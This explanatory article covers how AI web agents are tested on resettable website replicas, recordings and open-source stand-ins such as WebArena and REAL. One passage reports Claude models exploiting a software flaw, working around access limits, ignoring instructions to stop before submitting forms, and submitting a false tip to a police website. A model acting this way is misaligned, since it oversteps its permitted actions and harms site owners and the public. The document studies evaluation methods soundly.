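# Resettable replicas of commercial websites for testing AI web agents

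## Why researchers test web agents on copies of websites

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. A user asks it to book a hotel room, for example, or find a printer that takes a certain cartridge, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons, then reports a result. OpenAI released Computer-Using Agent, a model for this kind of work, in January 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use that October. The obvious way to measure how often such systems succeed is to give them a list of tasks on real websites and count how many they complete.

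Many research groups now also test agents on replicas, which are working applications that imitate a live site (a real website in public use) or a kind of site. A replica runs on the researchers' own computers with its own database, which they can restore to its exact starting state after each trial. An agent can buy, cancel and send messages there without any parcel or message reaching anybody. However, an agent could do well on a copy of a travel site and badly on the travel site itself, so the value of a score depends heavily on how closely the copy matches the original.

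### What a web agent sees and does

A web agent might be asked to book the cheapest hotel room in Lisbon with free cancellation, for two adults, from 14 to 16 March. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to the browser and determines what the model can see and do. At each step, the harness gives the model a description of the current page, the model replies with one action, and the harness performs it in the browser and returns the result.

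The description can take three forms, which designers sometimes combine. A screenshot shows the visible part of the page as a person would see it, including prices, photographs and pop-up windows, but the model has to work out where to click. The page code is the text from which the browser draws the page. It contains every link and label, along with a lot of styling and scripts, and sometimes things that never appear on the screen. The accessibility tree is a structured list that browsers produce for the screen readers that blind people use. It gives each element's role and name, such as a text box named "Check-in" or a button named "Reserve". It is short and exact where developers labelled things properly, but it leaves out what the photographs show.

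Early agents mostly worked from page code or accessibility trees, and newer ones also read the rendered page. *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 rebuilt websites, gives its own agent a 1,280-by-1,000-pixel screenshot, a line of text about the last action's result, and the history of the run so far. The agent acts through tools such as a mouse click, and on most benchmarks it has 30 steps to finish.

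For the Lisbon task, the agent might click the destination box, type the city, pick the dates and number of guests, and submit the search. It would then sort the results by price, filter for free cancellation, and open the first hotel. It should read the conditions there, because free cancellation may not apply to the cheapest room. It would then select the room, enter the guest's name, and click the button to confirm the booking. The agent never sees the hotel's records, so it knows how many rooms are left only if a page displays the number.

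An agent's success rate depends heavily on the combination of model and harness. In *WebHarbor*, GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% of 306 tasks with a harness built around screenshots and mouse actions, and 79.7% of the same tasks with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that the team had equipped with browser tools. The older GPT-4.1 completed 26.4% with the first harness but only 1.0% with OpenCode. Scores from different harnesses are therefore weak evidence of which site was easier.

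### Four obstacles on live sites

Much of the evidence about live testing comes from two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that run agents on live websites. WebVoyager (He et al., 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, and Online-Mind2Web (Xue et al., 2025) has 300 tasks on 136 websites.

Live websites change. A hotel closing, a shop dropping a product or a redesign moving a filter can leave a task with no answer, or with a different answer from the one on file. *WebHarbor* reports that this content drift had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks out of date, or roughly 140 of the 643. A task that names a date, like the Lisbon booking, expires on a known day. Maintainers can replace stale tasks, as those of Online-Mind2Web do periodically, but then agents tested before and after a replacement are tested on different sets of tasks.

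Many sites also try to keep automated visitors out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, or with services such as Cloudflare that filter out suspected bots. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. That share must depend on the tester's browser and network, so it could differ in another laboratory. An agent's score also depends on how the tester counts blocked tasks. If 114 of the 300 tasks are blocked and an agent completes 93 of the other 186, its score is 50% when the tester excludes the blocked tasks and 31% when the tester counts them as failures.

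*WebHarbor* excludes invalid trials from its live results. This is fair to the agent, since a CAPTCHA doesn't measure its skill at booking hotels, but it makes agents harder to compare. Different agents are blocked on different tasks, and in a comparison of three agents, only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three. The remaining sites are also unlikely to be a random sample, because heavily defended sites are the first to be excluded, and airlines and large shops have more reason than most to defend themselves.

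An agent exploring real websites may also interfere with other users or violate a platform's policies, as Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) warn in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. Their paper introduces VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent rebuilds websites for training. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of such behaviour by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

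One incident happened during a task very similar to a web-agent test. On 18 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip through the site's form. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later.

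Testers sometimes try to avoid such effects by telling the agent to stop at the last button, but the agent may not comply. In a second incident, Fortune reports, the model submitted forms on a government website, which Anthropic did not name, instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but it still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut covers all evaluations and lasts until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Prokerala describes a narrower curb, on some types of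 internet access during testing. While such a rule is in force, a laboratory can measure browsing only on sites it hosts itself.

Concern about consequences also limits which tasks live benchmarks include. Neither WebVoyager nor Online-Mind2Web requires the agent to log in. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents in the *WebHarbor* comparison, 128 were information retrieval tasks, in which the agent finds a fact, a price or a page. An agent can score well on such tasks without completing a purchase.

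The last obstacle is confirming that the agent did the task correctly. Suppose the agent reports that it has booked the room in Lisbon. A tester on the live site sees only what any visitor sees, and can't check the database for the dates, the number of guests, the cancellation terms or a second room booked by mistake. Live benchmarks therefore tend to use a model judge, a language model that judges from the agent's final answer and screenshots whether the task was done. On a replica, the tester can write a verifier, a program that decides this by checking the data the application has stored.

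On *WebHarbor*'s own test tasks, where both methods were available, verifiers passed 86.7% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and a model judge passed 95.4%. The gap alone does not show which was right, and *WebHarbor* acknowledges that both methods may overlook valid alternative solutions or subtle failures. But a verifier's mistakes are easier to find, because anyone can read its code and run it again on the same records.

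### A replica as states, actions and a starting point

A little notation makes it clearer what the tester gains. A replica has five components:

- a set of **states** *S*, where a state *s* is everything the application has stored at a given moment, including bookings, carts, messages and the page that the agent's session has open;
- a set of **actions** *A*, such as clicking a button or typing into a box;
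- a **transition rule** *T*, which gives the next state for any state and action: *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*);
- an **observation rule** *O*, which gives what the agent sees in a state: *o* = *O*(*s*);
- a **seed database**, the fixed set of records that, together with a fixed opening page, makes up the starting state *s*₀.

A trial begins in state *s*₀. The agent receives the observation *O*(*s*₀) and chooses an action *a*₁. The replica then moves to state *s*₁ = *T*(*s*₀, *a*₁) and displays *O*(*s*₁). This repeats until the agent stops, leaving the replica in a final state *s*ₙ. Throughout the trial, the agent sees only the observations. The verifier takes the final state itself and the agent's answer, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

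On a live site, the next state depends on the agent's action and on whatever other visitors and the owner do in the meantime. The transition rule *T* and the observation rule *O* change whenever the company ships new code. If the site blocks bots, *O* returns a CAPTCHA instead of the page. The tester can't choose the starting state *s*₀ or read the final state *s*ₙ.

A website's pages carry out the observation rule by turning records into a list of Lisbon hotels with prices and photographs. When the agent presses "Reserve", the page sends a request to the server logic, which carries out the transition rule. It checks that a room is free on both nights, works out the price, adds a row to the table of bookings and lowers the count of free rooms by one. The database holds those rows. Chae and colleagues describe their replicas similarly, as a combination of application code, a database and a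 programming interface that lets a verifier query the database. For the Lisbon task, a verifier would check that exactly one new booking exists and that it has the right hotel, dates and guests. A carefully written verifier would also check that nothing else has changed.

A reset returns the replica to its seed database between trials. Without it, bookings from one trial can distort the results of the next. Suppose that in the seed database the cheapest suitable hotel costs 82 euros and has one free room, and the next cheapest costs 95 euros. In the first trial, the agent books the room at 82 euros and passes. If nobody resets the replica, that hotel is full when the second trial starts. An agent that searches carefully will then book the room at 95 euros, which is now the correct choice, but the verifier will fail it because the expected answer is still the first hotel. Another agent might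 find the first trial's booking in the list of existing bookings and declare the task done. A verifier that checks only for a booking at the right hotel would pass it.

So the second trial is a different task with the same name, and its result depends on which agent went first. A success rate of six in ten is meaningful only if all ten attempts started from *s*₀. Training by reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts and the successful ones shape its later behaviour, also requires a consistent starting state, but over many more attempts, so the speed of each reset matters. A reset in *WebHarbor* takes 6.7 seconds on average.

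Resets can also fail without anybody noticing. Chae and colleagues had four graduate students check a sample of VeriEnv's automatic verifiers, and the students judged 76% of them correct. The most common source of error was a reset that refilled the database with different random numbers, so that the records no longer matched the answers the verifier expected. This is content drift within the replica, but the researchers could detect and repair it by rerunning their validation programs. A reset must also restore the replica's date, because a booking for 14 March becomes impossible on 15 March, whatever the database holds.

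### Visual and functional fidelity

Researchers can control a replica, but it may not match the original site. Visual fidelity is how closely the replica's pages match what the live site shows, which in the notation above is a comparison of the two observation rules. Functional fidelity is how closely the replica's responses to actions match the live site's, which is a comparison of the two transition rules.

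A replica can reproduce a site's appearance without its behavior, or the reverse. *WebHarbor* compares several imitations of Amazon's storefront and reports that one, from the CUA-Gym suite, had the structure of the page but filled the product slots with generic pictures of scenery. Even if search and checkout worked perfectly on such a site, an agent could not pick out a red kettle by its photograph. A replica of a hotel site might instead look right in every detail but accept any booking immediately. If the live site adds a city tax on the last page, or releases the room after ten minutes without payment, an agent that cannot handle that will pass on the replica and fail on the live site.

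Which kind of fidelity matters more depends partly on the harness. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree is unaffected by the photographs, but a button with no label can stop it. The reverse is true of an agent that works from screenshots. The contents of the seed database affect both kinds of fidelity and the difficulty of the tasks. Finding the cheapest room among ten hotels is easier than finding it among three thousand, so *WebHarbor* includes plausible alternatives and near misses. Fidelity errors can push a score either way, so no fixed discount can convert a replica score into a live-site score. A catalogue with too few items raises the score, and a filter that does nothing when clicked lowers it.

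Researchers don't attempt complete copies of commercial websites, since Amazon's catalogue alone would be too large to reproduce. WebArena, an earlier benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, imitates kinds of sites, such as a shop and a forum, rather than the sites of particular companies. *WebHarbor* limits each replica to the pages, data and actions that its tasks require, plus some surrounding content. This is sensible, but it means that how closely a replica matches the live site depends on which parts the agent reaches. An agent that goes straight to the right hotel sees only what the builders copied with care. If it takes a wrong turn, tries the map view or opens the help page, it may reach a less detailed part of the replica, where its chance of recovering may be quite different from what it would be on the live site.

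## Recorded pages and open-source stand-ins: World of Bits, WARC-Bench and WebArena

Researchers can avoid rebuilding a website in two ways. They can record the traffic between a browser and a live site and play it back later, which preserves the company's own pages. Or they can install open-source software that does the same job, such as a program for running web shops, and fill it with data. This stand-in is a complete working application, but it does not copy any particular company's site.

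### How recording and replay work

When a browser opens a page, it sends a series of requests to the site's servers. Each request has an address and may carry data, such as the contents of a form. The servers respond with the page's text, a script or a photograph. A recorder saves every request with its response. During replay, a server on the researchers' own machine looks up each request from the browser and returns the saved response, so the page appears without contacting the live site.

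*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) recorded web traffic to create fixed tasks from websites that change. Crowdworkers wrote questions that could be answered on real websites, then demonstrated how to answer them with a keyboard and mouse. The recorded traffic served as an offline approximation of each site. Agents trained by imitating demonstrations and by trial and error could complete a range of the tasks.

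*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) records sites as web archives, using a file format for preserving websites. One file holds the pages, style sheets, scripts, images and videos from a recording session, plus technical details of each exchange with the server. Researchers can add a site to the benchmark by adding a recording. Every run opens a fresh copy of the file, which resets the site without further work.

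WARC-Bench has 438 short tasks that a person can complete in 1 to 20 actions each. An agent might have to pick a start date, type "MacBook Pro" into a spreadsheet cell or work out a towing fee from a page of charges. The 200 test tasks use recordings of real websites. The other 238 tasks are for development, with 60 on real sites and 178 on pages that a language model generated. The 29 real sites include GitHub, Zendesk, Kaiser Permanente and Google Earth. Verifiers grade every task. For example, one reads the position of a slider from the page, and another checks that the reported towing fee is 657.

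Tasks like these work in replay because much of a modern website runs inside the browser. A date picker or a slider is a script that the browser downloads and then runs by itself. The recording contains that script, so the date picker behaves as it did on the live site when it was recorded. But when a page needs something from the company's server, the recording can supply only what the server sent during the recording.

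### What happens when an agent makes an unrecorded search

Suppose a researcher recorded a hotel site while searching for rooms in Lisbon from 14 to 16 March, and an agent working on the recording searches for Porto.

1. The agent clicks the destination box and types "Porto". The letters appear, because the site's own script handles typing. If the script also asks the server for suggested destinations, it gets no useful reply, and the list of suggestions stays empty.
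2. The agent clicks "Search". The script puts together a request with the city, the dates and the number of guests, and often a session number and the current time.
3. The replay server ignores the session number and the time, which differ on every visit, and looks for the rest in its index. It finds an entry for Lisbon and none for Porto.
4. The server has no hotel database, so it can't work out an answer. WARC-Bench's server displays an error at this point. A server that accepts loose matches could instead return the Lisbon hotels.
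5. The agent now sees an error page, or Lisbon hotels in response to a search for Porto. It may try again, go back or report that the site is down.

On the live site, an agent that typed the wrong city would see hotels in Porto and could correct its mistake. On the recorded site it gets an error, and so does an agent that types "Lisbon city centre", even though that isn't a mistake. Recording more searches helps only a little because the combinations multiply. With 50 cities, 60 arrival dates, 10 lengths of stay and 4 party sizes, a search form can produce 120,000 different requests.

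Purchases and account changes are even harder to reproduce from a recording. If the researcher also recorded a booking, an agent that enters a different guest name sends a request that isn't in the file. An agent that enters exactly the recorded name gets the recorded confirmation page, but the server doesn't store a booking for a verifier to check. The user's list of bookings also stays the same, because the server has only one version of it. The recording contains some observations from a single path through the site, but the transition rule, which determines how each action changes the site's state, stayed on the company's servers.

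Bot detection also interferes with recording. Srivastava and colleagues report that they often could not archive websites that use Cloudflare or block robots, and they chose their 29 sites partly because those sites could be recorded. Heavily defended sites therefore tend to be missing from recorded benchmarks, as they are from live testing.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the WARC-Bench test set at publication, 64.8%, and GPT-5 scored 51.3%. On the 60 real-site development tasks, three people averaged 87.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.7%.

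Srivastava and colleagues also observe that agents do worse on recordings of real sites than on generated pages. GPT-5 completed 72.7% of the development tasks on generated pages and 61.7% of those on real sites. They take this as a reason to include real sites in benchmarks. However, the two sets contain different tasks, and GPT-5 scored another ten points lower on the test set, which uses only real sites, than on the real-site development tasks. Differences in task difficulty could therefore explain the whole gap.

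### Weblica: recordings plus generated sites

In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) at Apple automated the recording process to produce training material. An agent browses a live site while the system saves all the traffic. The system then replays the session and uses the requests that fail to match to identify which parts changed between visits. It writes rules for that site that tell the replay server to ignore those changes. It also makes up responses for requests that don't affect the page, such as those that collect visitor statistics. Finally, it tests the rules by replaying the session with the network cut off.

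The team kept a recording only if the agent could complete its task from the saved responses. This left 15,600 recorded environments and tasks from an initial pool of tasks on 146,000 websites. The filter removes tasks that replay can't support, but also those that were too hard for the agent, a model of moderate size. The remaining tasks are probably easier than tasks on the web as a whole, which matters less for training than it would for a test.

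For tasks that change data on a site, Weblica adds generated websites. A coding agent, Claude Code, writes each site around a skill such as date selection, a subject such as banking or yoga studios, and a visual style. The sites have no server or database and save data, such as cart items, in the browser's local storage. The collection has about 2,800 sites, and none copies a particular company's site.

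Kar and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of environment separately, then tested it on live websites. The success rates were:

| Live benchmark | Before training | Trained on recordings | Trained on generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (varied sites) | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

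Both kinds of training transferred to live sites, and training on generated sites worked better than training on exact recordings on two of the three benchmarks. The difference on DeepShop is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The generated sites may have helped because agents could do more on them, or because the recorded tasks were too easy. In either case, a model can learn useful browsing skills from sites that don't closely resemble any real site. Fidelity still matters in testing, where the score is supposed to represent performance on particular sites.

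### WebArena: existing software with real data

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, decided which kinds of site to include by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They settled on shops, forums, code hosting and content management, and found open-source software for each:

- The shop runs on Adobe Magento, a program for online stores, and has about 90,000 products with descriptions, images and reviews from real online shops.
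- The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and contains 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities.
- The code-hosting site runs on GitLab's own software and has 300 repositories.
- The content management site is the part of Magento where a shop owner edits products and handles orders, with Magento's official sample data.

The agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, an offline English Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. It starts logged in as a user with a history, such as a shop customer who has placed more than 35 orders in two years.

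These sites vary in how closely they match commercial ones. The GitLab stand-in runs the same software as the real service, so an agent that can manage a repository there can very likely do so on other GitLab sites. The shop is realistic in that it runs on Magento, which real stores use, but its menus, filters and checkout differ from Amazon's.

### Resetting a container, and what it costs

Each WebArena site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds a program, its database and everything else it needs to run. Starting the image creates a container, a running copy that the agent can change. To reset the site, the tester stops and deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image. This undoes every order, post and file deletion from the previous trial, because it restores the whole application rather than only the database tables listed for reset.

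Resetting is also slow, taking from a few seconds to one minute depending on the site, according to Zhou and colleagues. Resetting after each of the benchmark's 812 tasks would take up to 13.5 hours, although testers can skip the reset after tasks that only read information. Zhou and colleagues consider the delay small compared with the time the language model takes. That is reasonable for testing, but less so for training. Each training step for Weblica's model used 1,024 attempts, and at one minute per reset, a single copy of a site would need 17 hours just to reset between them. Weblica's generated sites reset in 50 to 150 milliseconds, so 1,024 resets take under three minutes.

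The images are also large. The original GitLab image takes up more than 100 gigabytes, according to the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected edition of the benchmark. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that presents sites in designs from different periods, lists WebArena's Wikipedia at 89 gigabytes. The *WebArena-Verified* release notes (2026) describe images up to 92% smaller and a map that needs one container instead of five.

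Wikipedia and the map still need separate downloads, which can fail. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new interface for web agents, reports results on 789 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. Srivastava and colleagues ran WebArena without the map tasks because of technical problems with an online map service. A self-hosted benchmark can therefore lose tasks even though its websites never change.

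### How WebArena grades, and what an audit found

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create a {site 1} account identical to my {site 2} one". For questions, the original verifiers compare the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match requires identical text. An inclusion match requires the reference to appear in the answer. A fuzzy match uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same thing, for answers such as "2h58min" that can be written in many ways. For tasks that change a site, a program finds the relevant record or page and checks it for the expected contents. For example, if the agent has to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program opens the newest post and checks its forum and text.

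These rules can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. An exact match rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones" when the reference is "Samantha Jones", while an inclusion match passes an agent that lists every customer, because the list includes the right name.

A team at the software company ServiceNow audited all 812 tasks and described the results in *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 workshop paper. The team found and rewrote instructions with unclear goals and checks that did not match the task. It also replaced text matching with comparisons that recognise types of data, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For the agent they tested, the changes cut the number of correct attempts marked as failures by about 11%.

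The audit also dealt with undeserved passes. In one example from ServiceNow's documentation, an agent is asked for data and opens the right page, but never reads anything from it. The original verifier passed this attempt because it checked only which page the agent had reached. In the corrected edition, the agent must return a structured answer stating the type of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found.

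ServiceNow also changed what the verifier examines. The corrected edition saves the traffic between the browser and the site during a trial, and the verifier searches that record for the requests the task should produce. This lets anyone regrade an old run without starting the websites.

The drawback is that the verifier now partly grades how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent called Baya, which can work through a site's programming interface instead of its pages. Such an agent might create the right record without sending the browser request that the verifier checks for. Where the original verifiers checked the answer or the resulting state of the site, the researchers restored them and kept ServiceNow's improved instructions. Their main evaluation covers 581 tasks.

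Grading problems may remain even in filtered subsets. The makers of WebArena-Lite selected its 165 tasks for correct verifiers, but *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of all 165, still found "a consistent gap between measured and observed performance".

### Scores on WebArena, and how far they agree with replay

In 2023, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. When the prompt included a sentence instructing GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that sentence raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

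By June 2026, the highest score on a leaderboard kept by the company Steel.dev was 74.3%, from WebTactix, a system running the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2. That is close to the students' result, but the comparison is rough. The score counts 594 successes out of 799 tasks and excludes 13 marked as not applicable. Out of all 812 tasks, it would be 73.2%. The strongest models of late 2026 might well score higher.

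Grading also differs between entries. *Surfer 2* (2025), another agent system, used an evaluation that could include a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, and its developers added prompts for particular categories of site. Two WebArena percentages may therefore come from different tasks, prompts and definitions of success.

The corrected edition has a similar problem. Its "Hard" subset had 137 tasks in the paper but has 258 in the later release.

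Newer stand-ins leave agents more room for improvement. *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, includes audio and video and runs each task in isolation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 37.0%.

Srivastava and colleagues ran six models with the same harness on both WARC-Bench and WebArena, which gives some idea of whether short recorded tasks predict success on longer ones:

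| Model | WARC-Bench | WebArena, without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| The same model, trained on short tasks | 29.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.3% | 15.7% |
| The same model, trained on short tasks | 52.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 38.0% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that scores on WARC-Bench track performance on longer tasks. The trained models are the exception. Training raised the smaller one's score by 24.5 points on WARC-Bench but only 4.2 on WebArena. After training, the larger one scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on WARC-Bench but seven points lower on WebArena. Evidently, an agent can get much better at operating date pickers and menus without improving much at completing whole tasks.

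### What a rebuilt site can do that these cannot

A rebuilt site can answer searches that nobody recorded and store a booking for a verifier to check. Its builders can also add a sold-out hotel or a misleading result that almost matches the request, whereas a recording contains only what the live site showed at the time.

In return, rebuilt sites give up the original code, so a date picker that a recording would preserve is replaced by an imitation. Rebuilding also takes more work. In *WebAnything*, which describes a system that reconstructs sites automatically, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that copies built with human help need separate engineering for every site. For testing whether an agent can operate an awkward form on a real page, a recording takes less work and is more faithful.

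The main advantage of rebuilding a site over using an open-source stand-in is that builders can choose which site to imitate. They can copy a particular airline or room-rental service, including its layout and order of steps, even if no open-source program resembles it. WebArena has no site for booking flights or hotels.

But a stand-in is usually more complete than a rebuilt site. Magento and GitLab serve real businesses, so they include permissions, error messages and settings pages that no benchmark task needs. An agent that takes a wrong turn in WebArena's GitLab is still in a fully working GitLab, whereas a wrong turn in one of *WebHarbor*'s replicas can lead to a less detailed part of the site. WebArena is therefore better for testing whether an agent can recover from its mistakes, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether the agent could book a room on Airbnb.

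## REAL: eleven consumer sites rebuilt with their state kept in the browser

REAL is a benchmark of 112 tasks for AI agents on replicas of eleven consumer websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and LinkedIn. AGI, Inc., a company that develops AI agents, announced it on 18 April 2025, and *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Unlike recordings of websites, the replicas can take a booking that nobody has made before, and unlike WebArena's shop and forum, they copy named companies. The replicas have no server database and store the agent's changes in its own browser. This makes REAL easy to share and quick to reset, but it also lets the agent access the records used to grade it.

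### The eleven sites

The makers chose sites with heavy traffic and economic importance. They also wanted the sites to test a range of skills, such as filling in payment forms, reading maps and filtering long lists.

| Replica | Original | What an agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Omnizon | Amazon | Search for products, fill a cart, check out |
| Staynb | Airbnb | Find, book and review holiday rentals |
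| FlyUnified | United Airlines | Search for flights, choose seats, buy tickets |
| DashDish | DoorDash | Customise and order restaurant meals |
| OpenDining | OpenTable | Reserve restaurant tables |
| UDriver | Uber | Compare fares and request rides |
| GoMail | Gmail | Read, label, delete and send email |
| GoCalendar | Google Calendar | Schedule and change events |
| NetworkIn | LinkedIn | Edit a profile, search for contacts |
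| TopWork | Upwork | Post jobs, apply for them, manage contracts |
| Zilloft | Zillow | Filter property listings, contact managers |

All eleven replicas use React and Next.js, two popular toolkits for websites that run largely inside the browser. Their buttons, menus and form fields come from one library, Material UI. Airbnb and United each have their own designs for these elements, so the replicas probably look more alike than the originals do.

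Garg, in *Introducing REAL Bench*, calls the sites "near-exact replicas" and argues that an agent that can do a task on a replica should also be able to do it on the real website. In the paper, Garg and colleagues are more careful, stating in a disclaimer that the sites copy core interaction flows but do not represent the full functionality or appearance of the originals. They report no comparison with the live sites and did not run any agent on both, so the claim that success carries over to the real websites is untested.

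### Fixed data, locked dates and browser storage

REAL holds constant everything that could vary between trials, including prices, availability and the messages on the page. It also locks the dates and time zones, so a booking for 12 December never expires. The content, some of which is AI-generated, therefore doesn't change over time unless someone edits the sites.

Every site opens with the user already logged in, and none has CAPTCHAs or bot detection. REAL scores therefore don't measure whether an agent can log in or get past the blocking that agents often meet on live sites.

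The replicas keep their state in localStorage, a small store that the browser maintains separately for each website. It holds named values that remain available when the user reloads the page or opens a second tab. Many websites use it for minor things such as display preferences, but REAL's sites use it for carts, bookings and messages.

The transition rule also runs in the browser. When an agent confirms a booking on Staynb, the page's script works out the result and writes it to localStorage. The rule was written for REAL and is built into the page, much as in Weblica's generated sites.

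Each replica has four special addresses for the tester or the harness:

- **/config** starts a trial and applies any settings the tester has chosen.
- **/finish** displays the difference between the starting state and the current one, and the tester can open it at any point.
- **/submit** ends a trial that counts towards the public leaderboard, and captures the final state and the agent's text answer.
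- **/clear** deletes the stored changes, which resets the site.

Researchers can also use these addresses to test a closed commercial agent without altering it. The agent only has to open the starting address, do the task and finish at /submit, with its answer written into the address.

### One Staynb booking, from configuration to grade

In the paper's opening example, a user wants to spend 12 to 14 December at the last place they stayed in London with at least 4.5 stars. The agent must book it and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay.

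1. The harness opens a new browser at Staynb's /config address, adding the identifiers of the task and the run.
2. The agent receives the request and a description of the page. By default, AGI, Inc.'s *AGI SDK*, the software kit for running REAL, supplies a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and allows 25 steps.
3. The agent looks through the user's past trips. If the latest London stay has only 4.2 stars, it has to go further back.
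4. It opens the right listing, picks the dates and confirms. The page's script adds a booking to localStorage.
5. It writes to the landlord, and the script stores the message too.
6. The agent opens /submit, or simply stops if the tester is running the benchmark privately. The harness saves the final contents of localStorage and any text answer.
7. The verifier works out what changed between the first and last states and compares the changes with the expected values.

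The grading rule gives no partial credit. Let Δ be the difference between the starting state *s*₀ and the final state *s*ₙ, and let *E* be the list of expected entries, each with a name *k* and a value *v*. The score for actions, *r*_A, is 1 if Δ(*k*) = *v* for every entry in *E*, and 0 otherwise. A booking with the wrong dates, such as 12 to 15 December, therefore scores 0, the same as no booking.

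In other tasks, the agent must find information, such as the number of restaurants in a category or the number of events in a month across several calendars. A model judge compares the agent's answer with the task's rubric, which describes what a correct answer must contain, and gives a score *r*_R of 1 or 0. Some tasks require both an action and an answer, such as buying an item and reporting the final cost. The overall score is then *r*_A × *r*_R, so the agent must get both parts right.

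Exact matching suits dates, which have one correct value, but the message to the landlord could be worded well in many ways. A verifier can confirm that the message went to the right recipient, but a human or a model has to judge its content. The rule also covers only the entries in *E*, so an agent that books a second flat by mistake will still pass unless a condition excludes extra bookings.

At least one outside team preferred REAL's model judge to its check of browser storage. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) ran all 112 tasks and used the judge because they considered it more accurate. They give no figures to support this, but their choice is a reason not to assume that a verifier is right just because it is a program.

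A later version of the paper, which Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds partial credit for 63 of the 112 tasks by recording which subtasks the agent completed. In the Staynb example, this could distinguish an agent that booked the flat but left out the message from one that never found the flat. The main score still counts only complete successes.

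### Delays, errors and impossible requests

Testers can make UDriver, the replica of Uber, fail on demand, which they can't do with Uber itself. One setting in the /config address makes the search for a driver fail, and another makes the booking fail. Other settings lengthen the wait for a driver, change the fare calculation or load data for New York. On GoMail, testers can set the number of conversations in the inbox.

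Two settings apply to every site. One simulates a network delay, two seconds by default. The other removes the accessibility labels, which affects agents that read the accessibility tree but not those that work from screenshots alone. A tester can therefore change only one condition and attribute any difference in the score to it, apart from the model's own variation between runs.

The task set also includes requests that no agent can fulfil, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist or paying with an invalid card. The agent should report the problem, and the software kit provides an action for this. An agent fails if it books another flight and claims success. On a live site, a tester couldn't rely on a flight staying unavailable.

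*StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs web pages in controlled ways, rates REAL as realistic and reproducible but lists it as not supporting controlled disturbances. This overlooks the /config settings, but it fairly describes the published scores, because Garg and colleagues do not compare the same agents with and without faults.

Kara and colleagues made such a comparison with their own tool, which sits between the browser and the website and alters the traffic. They ran GPT-4o with REAL's standard agent:

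| Condition | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 17.0% | 18.6 |
| Network errors | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| Network errors, with advice to refresh the page | 3.6% | 19.0 |
| Server errors | 7.1% | 12.8 |
| Server errors, with advice to refresh the page | 8.9% | 19.7 |

People usually reload an error page, but GPT-4o tended to give up early. When the prompt told it to reload, it kept going for longer but completed hardly any more tasks. The added advice changed the results by one or two tasks out of 112, which could be chance. The drop from 17.0% is much larger, at 11 to 14 tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may cope better, but a score from a replica that never fails is evidently a poor measure of how an agent handles an unreliable site.

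### The first results, from April 2025

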